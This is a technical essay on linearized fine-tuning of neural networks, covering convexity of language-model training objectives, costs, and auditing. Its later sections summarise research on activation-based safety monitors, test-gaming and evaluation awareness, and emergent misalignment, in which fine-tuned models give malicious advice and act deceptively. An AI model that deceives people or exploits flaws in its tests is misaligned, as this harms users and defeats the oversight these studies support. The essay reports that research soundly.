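The tangent features are too large to compute for every image. A ResNet-50 with about 24 million weights and 102 flower labels has some 2.4 billion of them per photograph, which would take up almost 10 gigabytes. But the model's output depends on them only through their product with the weight change $\delta$. The matrix of all the tangent features for one input is called the Jacobian, so this is a Jacobian-vector product. A program can calculate it without writing out the matrix.

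The program carries two quantities through the network, each layer's normal value $z$ and the rate $\dot z$ at which that value would change if the weights moved in the direction $\delta$. A layer that multiplies its input by the weights $W$ turns them into

$$Wz \qquad \text{and} \qquad W\dot z + \Delta W\, z,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the layer's part of $\delta$. The first term of the new rate passes on the change from earlier layers, and the second adds the change in this layer's own weights. At a ReLU, the rate goes through unchanged if the unit is on and becomes zero if it is off. At the end, the program adds the final rate to the pretrained network's output.

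In the two-weight network $f(x; a, b) = a \cdot \max(0, bx)$ from the first section, the pretrained weights were both 1, and the optimum with $\lambda = 0.5$ increased each by 0.4. For the input 1, the first layer has a value of 1 and a rate of 0.4. The ReLU leaves both unchanged because its input is positive. The second layer has a value of 1 and a rate of $1 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.8$. Their sum is 1.8, the same output as before.

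Liu and colleagues derive the corresponding formulas for transformers. Attention requires the product rule because it multiplies several quantities that all depend on the weights, but the result is still a series of matrix multiplications much like those in the original layer.

The paper's formula for GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, uses the wrong slope. GeLU multiplies its input $x$ by the probability $\Phi(x)$ that a standard normal variable is below $x$, so its slope is $\Phi(x) + x\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. The paper has $\Phi(x)$ in place of $\varphi(x)$, which gives a slope of 1.68 instead of 1.08 at $x = 1$. A model built with the wrong slope would still be linear in $\delta$ and have a unique optimum, but it would not be the Taylor approximation of the pretrained network. An auditor who used the correct formula would get different outputs from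 the same weights.

Calculating the slopes with standard software is safer because it avoids errors in formulas derived by hand. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues published a short wrapper for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, that linearizes a network automatically. Both sides could use a tested routine of this kind.

### Time and memory

A linearized model needs more computation than the original model because it carries two quantities through the network instead of one. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues estimate that it usually takes two to three times as long to produce an output. They estimate that calculating its gradients takes about twice as long and training needs about twice the memory.

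Measurements broadly agree for inference, the use of the finished model, and are lower for training:

| Quantity | Ordinary | Linearized | Increase | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time per image | 0.147 s | 0.204 s | 39% | Liu and colleagues |
| Inference time per image | 0.021 s | 0.065 s | 210% | Liu and colleagues |
| Peak memory in training | 8.5 GB | 11.5 GB | 35% | Porrello and colleagues |

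Liu and colleagues processed one image at a time, so larger batches would make both versions faster and might change the ratios. They say inference could require twice the computation, but their timings show a threefold increase.

The inference overhead will often matter more than the training overhead, because training happens once, while a popular service may run its model millions of times. The developer must also store both the pretrained weights and the weight change. This doubles the storage for a single model, although several models can share the same pretrained weights.

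Linearizing only the last block avoids most of the overhead because the earlier blocks run only once, as in the original network. ViT-L/16 has 24 blocks, so even tripling the work in the last one adds only about 8% to the total. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this version averaged 84.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 84.5% with seven blocks, although it did worse on cars. During training, the developer can also store each image's values from the fixed pretrained network and reuse them on every pass, as long as random augmentation doesn't change the images.

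A linearized model can save computation on the search for a learning rate. Achille and colleagues found that one effective learning rate worked almost equally well on six datasets, while ordinary fine-tuning needed a search for each task. A developer who would otherwise train five ordinary networks to find a good rate could use less computation overall with a linearized model, even though each training step is slower.

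But a model that has to pass the gradient check takes longer to train than per-image timings suggest, because it needs extra passes to get close enough to the optimum, and each pass is slower on a linearized model.

### Switching between the two models

Because inference with the linearized model takes three times as much computation, a developer might want to train the linearized model and then run the ordinary network with the resulting weights. Someone who already has an ordinary fine-tuned network might instead want to linearize it to make its behaviour easier to analyse.

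Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested linearizing afterwards. They took the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning and used them in the network's linear approximation around the pretrained weights. Accuracy on single tasks fell substantially for all three CLIP networks. They show the single-task results only as plots, but they give exact figures for models that add together the updates from all eight tasks (average accuracy in per cent):

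| Training and use | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary training, ordinary use | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Ordinary training, linearized use | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Linearized training, linearized use | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |

Linearizing after ordinary training lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points. The weights had adapted to a network in which changes in different layers multiply one another, and the linear approximation leaves those products out. Training the linearized model directly avoided this drop.

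The last row also shows that linearized training can improve accuracy when a developer combines updates. Adding linearized updates adds their effects on the outputs, while ordinary updates can interfere with one another in less predictable ways. In an extreme case, Porrello and colleagues added the eight updates at full strength, without tuning their scale, and the combined ViT-B/32 reached 76.7% with linearized updates and 32.0% with ordinary ones. But when they split each dataset's categories among several updates and tested the combined model on all the categories at once, ordinary updates did slightly better on all three datasets.

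Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did not test training a linearized model and then using the resulting weights in the ordinary network, which would remove the inference overhead. Taylor's theorem gives some idea of how much the outputs would change. For a smooth network and a small weight change, the difference between the two models' outputs shrinks with the square of the weight change. In the two-weight example, where the outputs were 1.8 and 1.96, halving the change in each weight reduces the difference from 0.16 to 0.04.

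A stronger penalty keeps the change small but worsens the fit. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2 in the same example reduces the difference from 0.16 to about 0.06, but the linearized model's output falls from 1.8 to 1.5, further from the target of 2. In a real network, the difference varies across inputs and is likely to be largest on tasks like aircraft and cars, where the weights have to move furthest. A developer who deploys the ordinary network gives up the guarantees and has to test it as a separate model.

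## Which language-model training objectives stay convex

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers that choose among at most a few hundred labels. A language model is also a classifier, but it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and does so again for every token of an answer. Developers train it in several stages with different objectives, and linearizing the network makes only some of those objectives convex.

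At each position in a text, the model outputs one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In a linearized language model, the logits are linear in the weights.

### Next-token training

Pretraining uses cross-entropy on the next token, and so does supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example answers. If the correct token is $y$, the loss at that position is

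$$-z_y + \log \sum_v e^{z_v},$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The first term is linear in the logits. The second is the normalizing term, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is convex. If the logits are linear in the weights, the loss is therefore convex in the weights, and so is its sum over all positions in all the answers. During training the model reads the example's actual preceding tokens, not its own output, so the tangent features at each position stay fixed. With a ridge penalty, supervised fine-tuning of a linearized language model has one optimum, although cross-entropy has no closed form for it.

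Convexity depends on the sign of the loss. Some unlearning methods raise a model's loss on unwanted text, which means minimizing the negative of that loss. The sign change makes the convex normalizing term concave, so the objective isn't convex even for a linearized model.

### Preference training

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Some train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, sets the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)})$. If the scores come from a linear head or a linearized network, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features, so it is convex.

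*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that does without the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. The loss for one pair is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, with

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the model's probability of the whole answer $y$ given the prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model before preference training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant.

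The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' logits, $S$, minus the sum of the normalizing terms at its positions, $A$. Substituting $S - A$ for each answer gives

$$-m = \beta\left[S_l - S_w + A_w - A_l\right] + \text{constant}.$$

If the logits are linear in the weights, $S_l$ and $S_w$ are linear, and $A_w$ and $A_l$ are convex. The loss is a convex, increasing function of $-m$, so it would be convex in the weights if $-m$ were. But $A_l$ enters $-m$ with a minus sign, so its contribution is concave.

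One weight is enough to show the effect. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and at one position in the rejected answer the logits are 0 for the token that appears there and $w$ for the other. Let nothing else depend on $w$, let $w$ start at 0, and take $\beta = 1$. The loss is then

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{2}{1 + e^w}\right).$$

The loss is 1.087 at $w = -4$ and 0.693 at $w = 0$. Halfway between them, at $w = -2$, a convex function could be no higher than 0.890, but the loss is 1.016.

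The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* cancels a different normalizing term, which depends only on the prompt and is therefore the same for both answers. The terms in $A_w$ and $A_l$ cancel only up to and including the first position where the answers differ, because after that the preceding text is different for each answer. DPO on a linearized model is therefore convex if every answer is a single token, but not in general.

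A strong enough ridge penalty can restore convexity. In the example, $\lambda$ has to be just above 0.05. In a real dataset, the penalty may have to outweigh the total curvature of the normalizing terms in all the rejected answers, which grows with the number and length of those answers. A penalty that strong could stop the model from learning much.

The alternative is to linearize the log-probability of the whole answer instead of the logits. If the reference is the starting model, the loss becomes

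$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\, d \cdot \delta}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the weight change and $d$ is the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability minus that of the rejected answer, both taken at the starting weights. This is logistic regression again, so a ridge penalty makes the optimum unique.

But the linearized log-probabilities no longer describe a valid set of probabilities. In the one-weight example, the first-order approximation gives the rejected token a log-probability of $-0.693 - w/2$. At $w = -4$ this is 1.307, which corresponds to a probability of 3.7. A developer can use the model to rank finished answers but can't sample text from it in the usual way. The developer could generate text by putting the weights into a model with linearized logits, but the training did not optimize that model.

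### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward model or an automatic test scores them, and training raises the expected score. The expected score isn't concave in the weights, even if the logits are linear in them, so maximizing it isn't a convex problem.

Suppose there are two possible answers with rewards 1 and 0, and $w$ is the difference between their logits. The expected reward is the probability of the better answer, $\sigma(w)$, which is an S-shaped curve. A ridge penalty may not be enough to give it a single peak. If the model starts at $w = -6$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the objective

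$$\sigma(w) - 0.01\,(w + 6)^2$$

has one peak at $w = -5.86$ and a much higher one at $w = 1.49$. Small steps from the starting point end at the lower peak, where the model gives the better answer 0.3% of the time. At the higher peak it would do so 82% of the time.

Developers usually add a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The objective is then concave in the probabilities and has a single optimum, and the derivation of DPO starts from that optimum. But developers train the model's weights, and the objective isn't generally concave in those.

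An auditor also has no fixed dataset on which to compute the gradient residual, because the model generates its own training answers. The auditor would have to sample new answers from the submitted model, which would give only a noisy estimate of the residual.

A developer can keep part of the process convex by sampling answers once, scoring them, and training a linearized model on the good ones with cross-entropy. The objective stays convex if better answers get more weight, but not if bad answers get negative weight, because that reverses the sign of their normalizing terms. Repeating these steps with answers from the updated model creates a new objective each time, so an auditor needs the sampled answers from every round.

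### Low-rank adapters

Developers often fine-tune language models with LoRA, which adds the product $BA$ of two small trained matrices to a frozen weight matrix. At rank 8, a 768 × 768 matrix needs 12,288 trained weights instead of 589,824. The product makes the objective nonconvex even if the rest of the network is linear.

Linearizing the product around its starting values $B_0$ and $A_0$ gives

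$$BA \approx B_0 A_0 + B_0\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A_0,$$

which leaves out $\Delta B\,\Delta A$. As Zheng and Proutiere (2026) describe in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, the default is to start with $B_0 = 0$ and a random $A_0$, so that the adapted model is initially identical to the pretrained one. The formula then reduces to $\Delta B\,A_0$. The matrix $A$ has no effect on the linearized model, the penalty keeps it at its starting value, and only $B$ moves.

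The optimum is unique for a given $A_0$, but it depends on the seed that produced $A_0$. With a single number in place of each matrix, an input of 1, a residual target of 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the fitted output is

$$\frac{A_0^2}{A_0^2 + 0.5}.$$

That is 0.67 if $A_0 = 1$ and 0.33 if $A_0 = 0.5$. In a real layer, the seed also determines which input features can affect the adapter's output, because the adapter responds only to the eight numbers that $A_0$ computes from the layer's 768 inputs.

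A higher rank makes the seed matter less. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) points out that LoRA's random matrix acts as a random projection of the full tangent features, and such projections approximately preserve inner products if the rank is high enough. The kernel matrix and the trained model are then close to those from full linearized fine-tuning. At rank 8 the approximation is rough. For one adapted matrix and one token, the inner product of a projected feature list with itself is typically off by about 50%, though the errors partly average out over many matrices.

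A developer who wants others to reproduce the optimum should therefore publish $A_0$, which takes little storage. For two adapted matrices in each of the 12 layers of RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the language model that Zhou and colleagues tested, $A_0$ contains 147,456 numbers, or about 0.6 megabytes.

Some newer methods calculate the starting matrices instead of drawing them at random. PiSSA uses the main components of the pretrained weight matrix, so another party can recompute the starting matrices from the published model. Other methods, including Zheng and Proutiere's, use the gradient on the fine-tuning data. Their starting matrices improve accuracy, but deleting one example changes every other example's tangent features, which is the problem described earlier for a trained output layer.

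### Fifty billion coefficients

The kernel form has one coefficient per training output, and a language model has an output for every token in the vocabulary at every position. A modest dataset of 10,000 answers with 100 tokens each, and a vocabulary of 50,000, gives

$$10{,}000 \times 100 \times 50{,}000 = 5 \times 10^{10}$$

coefficients. The coefficients alone would take up 200 gigabytes in single precision, and the kernel matrix would have $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Many language models have fewer weights than this dataset has outputs, so the kernel form loses its usual advantage.

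Some of these coefficients are redundant if the developer freezes the model's final matrix. A language model calculates its logits by multiplying a list of perhaps 4,096 values by this matrix. When the matrix is frozen, the tangent features of all 50,000 logits are combinations of the tangent features of those 4,096 values, so one coefficient per value gives exactly the same optimum as one per token in the vocabulary. That leaves about 4 billion coefficients, still far too many for a kernel matrix.

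With LoRA, working with the weights is more practical. The 147,456 trained weights in the RoBERTa-base example give an 87-gigabyte curvature matrix, which fits in the memory of a large server. But with cross-entropy, the developer has to recompute the matrix at every iteration of Newton's method. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 features per layer would have 2.1 million trained weights at the same rank, and its matrix would be 17.6 terabytes.

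Researchers who use the kernel form for language models therefore usually solve a smaller problem. Malladi and colleagues turn classification into filling in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" after a film review, and keep only the logits of the label words. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) also has one row of tangent features per label. It estimates the value of training examples by using the kernel model as a stand-in for a fine-tuned language model. The calculations can be exact for the kernel classifier, but they are only estimates for a language model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and they don't cover free text.

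Random projection can shorten the lists of tangent features. If the developer publishes the projection and deploys the compressed model, that model has its own exact optimum, and the formulas for checking and removal apply to it. If the developer uses the projection only to estimate properties of the uncompressed model, the result is approximate.

K-FAC, the approximation that Achille and colleagues used on images, needs an extra simplification for text because each layer applies the same weights to every token. According to Zheng and Proutiere, one version ignores interactions between tokens and another pools the tokens. As with images, using K-FAC in training doesn't change the optimum, but a removal step that relies on it is only approximate.

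Gradient descent and the gradient check don't need these matrices, so a developer can still train a linearized language model with supervised fine-tuning, and an auditor can still test the result. Calculating the effects of many individual examples becomes harder, because each example requires a large linear solve or an approximation.

### How close language-model fine-tuning is to linear

A developer who deploys a linearized model needs that model to be accurate, whether or not ordinary fine-tuning would also have behaved linearly. The near-linearity of ordinary fine-tuning matters to someone who wants to apply the formulas for linear models to an ordinary network.

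Malladi and colleagues tested both on RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights. They used 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label and repeated each experiment on five random subsets of the data. With either number of examples, the kernel model's accuracy was within 10% of the fine-tuned network's on 10 of the 14 tasks. The table shows six tasks with 64 examples per label:

| Task | What the model has to decide | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Kernel model (%) |
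|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| MR | Whether a film review is positive | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| MNLI | Whether a sentence follows, contradicts or does neither | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| SNLI | The same, for image captions | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| TREC | What kind of answer a question asks for | 93.2 | 77.8 |

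Using a prompt made a large difference. On tasks where the kernel model was within 3 points of fine-tuning with a prompt, the gap grew to as much as 16 points when a new output layer replaced the prompt. Malladi and colleagues explain that a good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the weights hardly have to move. Their prompt for TREC was only a colon, which may explain the poor result on that task. This fits the image experiments, where linearization lost most on the tasks furthest from pretraining.

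The test for near-linearity was to put the weights from ordinary fine-tuning into the linearized model. A task counted as linear if this model kept at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met this and the other criteria. The threshold is generous, and an auditor could not rely on it to predict individual answers.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tried to make ordinary fine-tuning more linear by penalizing changes to the weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA on SST-2 and on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. In the table, the output gap is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and its linearized counterpart, and the KL divergence compares their predicted probabilities. Accuracy is for the fine-tuned network.

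| Penalty $\lambda$ | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: KL | SST-2: accuracy (%) | CoLA: output gap | CoLA: KL | CoLA: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 74.6 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 91.2 | 1.12 | 0.14 | 79.6 |
| 1 | 3.22 | 0.55 | 92.8 | 1.27 | 0.18 | 80.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.40 | 0.58 | 92.4 | 1.28 | 0.16 | 80.2 |
| 0 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6 | 1.47 | 0.21 | 79.7 |

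Stronger penalties mostly brought the two models closer together, although on SST-2 a light penalty left a wider gap than no penalty. Accuracy fell clearly only at $\lambda = 50$. But the models were not very close to begin with. A KL divergence of 0.54 results when one model is 96.5% sure of an answer and the other is undecided between two. Even at $\lambda = 50$ on SST-2, the divergence corresponds to one model being 88% sure and the other undecided. These comparisons treat an average as if it described a single example.

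The theory supports less than the title suggests. It covers squared error and plain gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy and a variant of Adam. Its bound on the gap between the two models grows with training time, so it doesn't show that they stay close over a long run. The experiments also applied the penalty only where moving back towards the pretrained weights would reduce the loss. At the optimum of a ridge-penalized objective, moving back would increase the loss, so this rule would switch the penalty off there, and the method therefore doesn't lead to the optimum that an auditor would check.

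Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also estimated condition numbers for the kernel matrix, using 32 training examples. These ranged from about 10 on a set of film reviews to 11,618 on CoLA, depending on the task and on which weights they trained. A linearized model could therefore converge quickly on one language task and very slowly on another. They also fine-tuned two small text-generating models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, but reported only condition numbers and accuracy for these, not the gap to the linearized model.

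Both sets of results come from short classification tasks on a model that is tiny by current standards. Larger models might be closer to linear, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found for images, but small errors have more chances to change the output in long answers. If the linearized model outputs a different token early in an answer, the two models continue from different texts. Zheng and Proutiere also warn that in large language models, even small weight changes can make the losses of LoRA and full fine-tuning diverge.

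### A convex model on top of a frozen one

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) presents COALA, a convex preference method that doesn't linearize the language model. COALA freezes the model and trains a small network on the model's features. It builds on a 2020 result by Pilanci and Ergen that turns the training of a two-layer ReLU network into a convex problem.

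For a fixed dataset, each ReLU unit is on for some examples and off for the others, and the number of such patterns is finite. Within one pattern, the unit is linear. The convex problem gives each pattern its own weights and requires those weights to produce that pattern. If the original network has enough units, its best achievable loss is the same as the convex problem's. There are far too many patterns to list, so COALA draws a random sample. Feng and Pilanci cite results showing that the sampled problem has the same solution under mild conditions, and nearly the same solution otherwise.

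COALA then freezes the small network's first layer and trains its second layer on the preference pairs by logistic regression. Feng and Pilanci tested the method on six language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, with four datasets. They report that it performed competitively with DPO and needed as little as 17.6% of the computation.

An auditor may be unable to reproduce the trained model even though the training problem is convex. The logistic regression, as stated, has no ridge penalty, so it may have many optima, or none if the features separate the preferred answers perfectly. The first layer also depends on the random sample of patterns. The developer could solve both problems by adding a ridge penalty on the second layer and publishing the first layer.

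COALA also differs from DPO in what it trains. Feng and Pilanci write that it models the probability that people prefer one answer to another, not the probability that the language model generates a given text. The language model's own weights stay the same. The guarantee therefore covers a scoring model, and an auditor would also have to examine how its scores affect the text, which is a separate part of the system.

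### Safety training

Developers use the same objectives to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests as they use to teach it other behaviour. For a linearized model, supervised training on examples of refusals would be convex, but DPO on full answers and reinforcement learning would not.

For refusals, a developer could avoid the problem with DPO by training the model to begin every response with a single token that means either "answer" or "refuse". Because each option is one token long, the normalizing terms cancel and the objective for the preference between them is convex. This would cover only the decision to answer or refuse, not the text that follows. It is uncertain how accurately a linearized model would learn this decision, since Malladi and colleagues and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested tasks such as sentiment and grammar, not refusals.

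The convex method that fits most easily into current safety work is a linear classifier on a frozen model's activations, the internal values the model computes while reading or writing text. The developer collects activations from harmful and harmless examples and fits a logistic regression with a ridge penalty. The classifier is a linear head, so it has the same guarantees, and with 4,096 activation values its Hessian has only about 17 million entries.

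OpenAI runs classifiers of this general kind, which inspect the model's activations at every sampled token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools, and adds an estimated 20% to the inference computation for that activity. The article doesn't say whether the classifiers are linear, so it is unclear whether their training is convex.

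Fitting even a linear classifier to a language model's activations is a convex problem only for one fixed version of the model. Reinforcement learning changes the activations, so a developer who monitors a run has to either keep using a classifier fitted to an older version or fit a new one with a new optimum. The convexity guarantee covers only how the developer obtained the classifier's weights, so the developer still has to test whether the classifier catches dangerous behaviour.

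In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls meeting that standard an aspiration and doubts that it can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

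The guidelines call for evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes them, developers should clean the training data, avoid rewarding models that exploit flaws in their tests, and track whether models recognize that they are being tested. They should also attack their own containment systems to find weaknesses, store transcripts where nobody can alter them, and be able to pause a run automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

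A unique optimum would satisfy few of these requests, because they concern how the model behaves and what it can reach, and apply to a stage of training that isn't convex. Convex training could support the monitoring part of a safety case. A developer could show that a linear classifier is the optimum for a declared set of examples and calculate how much it depends on any group of them. If some labels later turned out to be wrong, the developer could correct the classifier and prove that the correction was complete, but the language model it monitors would still need ordinary testing.

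## What a known optimum says about behaviour

Once the data and the objective are fixed, a developer can calculate the linearized model's output for any chosen input without running gradient descent. With squared error, the kernel form gives the change in output as a weighted sum of the residual targets:

$$g(x) \cdot \delta^* = \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j(x)\, r_j, \qquad s(x) = (GG^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} G\, g(x).$$

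In the three-example problem, an input with a tangent feature of 3 gives A, B and C the weights $3/7$, $6/7$ and $3/7$. With residual targets of 1, 3 and 4, the model's output on that input rises by $33/7$, or about 4.71. The weights don't depend on the targets, so the developer can compute them once and use them to calculate the effect of any relabelling. For example, changing C's target from 4 to 0 would lower the output by $12/7$.

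Solving this system takes as much work as training the model in kernel form, so a developer who wants only one model gains little. Solving it is more useful for comparing several sets of labels on the same inputs, or for checking a fixed list of important cases, such as the test images for a medical device. Sun and Valaee use a similar formula to estimate how removing data would change the outputs on many test inputs at once.

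### A bound for every input

The ridge penalty also limits how far any output can move. If the weights don't change, the objective equals the initial squared error, $\|r\|^2$. The optimum can't be worse than that, so

$$\lambda\|\delta^*\|^2 \le \|r - G\delta^*\|^2 + \lambda\|\delta^*\|^2 \le \|r\|^2, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \|\delta^*\| \le \frac{\|r\|}{\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

The change in output is the inner product of the tangent features and the weight change, which can't exceed the product of their lengths. For every input $x$, then,

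$$|g(x) \cdot \delta^*| \le \|g(x)\| \, \frac{\|r\|}{\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

In the three-example problem, $\|r\|^2 = 1 + 9 + 16 = 26$ and $\lambda = 1$, so the weight can change by at most $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.10. It actually changes by 1.571. The formula for $\delta^*$ gives a bound half as large, 2.55, because along each independent direction it multiplies the residual targets by $\sigma/(\sigma^2 + \lambda)$, which never exceeds $1/(2\sqrt{\lambda})$. Here $\sigma$ measures how strongly the training outputs respond to that direction.

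Even the halved bound can be useless in practice. With a thousand images, pretrained outputs of zero, a target of 15 for each correct label and $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, the initial squared error is 225,000 and the halved bound allows a weight change of length 75,000.

The limit on the weight change also holds without convexity, for ordinary fine-tuning with a ridge penalty, as long as the run ends with an objective no higher than at the start. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove another limit for ordinary networks, which depends on how steeply the outputs can change near the pretrained weights. Linearization makes it easier to get from a limit on the weight change to a limit on the output change. For a linearized model, this takes only the tangent features at $w_0$, whereas for an ordinary network it takes a limit on the network's sensitivity everywhere between the old and new weights.

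The bound still depends on the input because the tangent features do. In the two-weight network from the first section, these features grow in proportion to $x$, so no single bound holds for all inputs. For images, pixel values have a limited range, so the bound has a maximum, but finding it means maximizing a non-linear function over all possible images.

### From outputs to conduct

A language model has too many possible inputs to check individually. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. Testing a sample is informative only if the untested prompts resemble the tested ones, and linearization doesn't make that more likely. The linearized model is still non-linear in its input, so two prompts that look alike to a person can have very different tangent features.

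Small changes in the logits can also have large effects. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 2.00 and 1.99, and the model always picks the higher one. Raising the second by 0.02 changes the choice, and possibly the rest of the answer. With random sampling, the chance of divergence grows with the length of the answer. If fine-tuning changes the chosen token 1% of the time at each position, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of diverging somewhere.

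Most of these divergences would be harmless rewording, but the logits alone don't show which ones matter. The kernel form gives only the logits that follow one particular text. To predict the model's behaviour, a developer would have to generate answers step by step and have someone judge them, which amounts to ordinary testing.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can affect a model's behaviour far beyond the training data. They fine-tuned language models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models then also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not do this, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts requested for teaching.

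*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect occurs across model families and sizes, even with rank-1 LoRA adapters, but that its cause remains contested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a few directions in the model's activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment to 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when the same number of random directions were removed.

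The form of the training data also affects misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same content as either advice or code. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

If emergent misalignment came from an unlucky choice among many solutions that fit the data equally well, a different run might avoid it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a search for such a run using different learning schedules, but no run clearly combined better behaviour on other topics with a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that the data and the pretrained weights matter more than the path of training, so giving the objective a single optimum would probably not help much.

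### Would a linearized model avoid the spread?

In a linearized model, training on one input changes the output for every other input with overlapping tangent features. Suppose a model has two weights, and the only training input has tangent features $(1, 1)$ and a residual target of 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each weight changes by 0.4 and the output on the training input rises by 0.8. The output on an unrelated prompt with tangent features $(1, 0)$ also rises, by 0.4, while the output on a prompt with $(1, -1)$ doesn't change.

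The developer can calculate this spread and reduce it. Adding the $(1, 0)$ prompt to the training data, with a target of no change, reduces the shift on that prompt from 0.4 to 0.18. The output on the original training input then rises by 0.73 instead of 0.8. But this protects only the prompts the developer thought to include and others with similar tangent features.

No published experiment appears to have tested a linearized language model for emergent misalignment. The closest evidence comes from a related effect, subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, a teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits. A student network with the same starting weights then trains on images of random noise, learning to copy extra outputs of the teacher that had no role in the digit task. The student's training includes no digits or labels, yet it classifies digits much better than chance.

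*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a first-order approximation. The two kinds of output share most of the network's weights, so their gradients overlap. In the simplest case, where teacher and student each take one small step, the student's digit outputs can't move against the direction in which the teacher improved. The argument uses only first-order terms, so it also applies to linearized networks, where training on one kind of output can still change another.

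The overlap can be very small. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075 between the gradients for the two tasks, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The students still averaged 55.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, though individual runs ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%. Training a linearized student to its optimum would remove the variation caused by data order, but the starting weights and the noise images would still affect the result.

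Two findings about language models also suggest that a linearized model could develop emergent misalignment. First, if the directions behind emergent misalignment already exist in the pretrained model, a linearized model can use them without learning new features. Second, the similarity of prompts' activations in the pretrained model predicts much of where harmful behaviour spreads. Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned models with 14 to 32 billion weights on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average training prompt's. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm.

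That figure overstates how well the method predicts single answers, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the layer that gave the best result. But in a linearized model, similarities at the pretrained weights completely determine the spread. I therefore expect linearization to let us calculate the spread for chosen prompts, but not to prevent it.

The choice of layers may matter more than linearization. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that training only the last three layers can teach a narrow behaviour without spreading unsafe behaviour to other topics. A developer could try linearizing and training only the last few layers.

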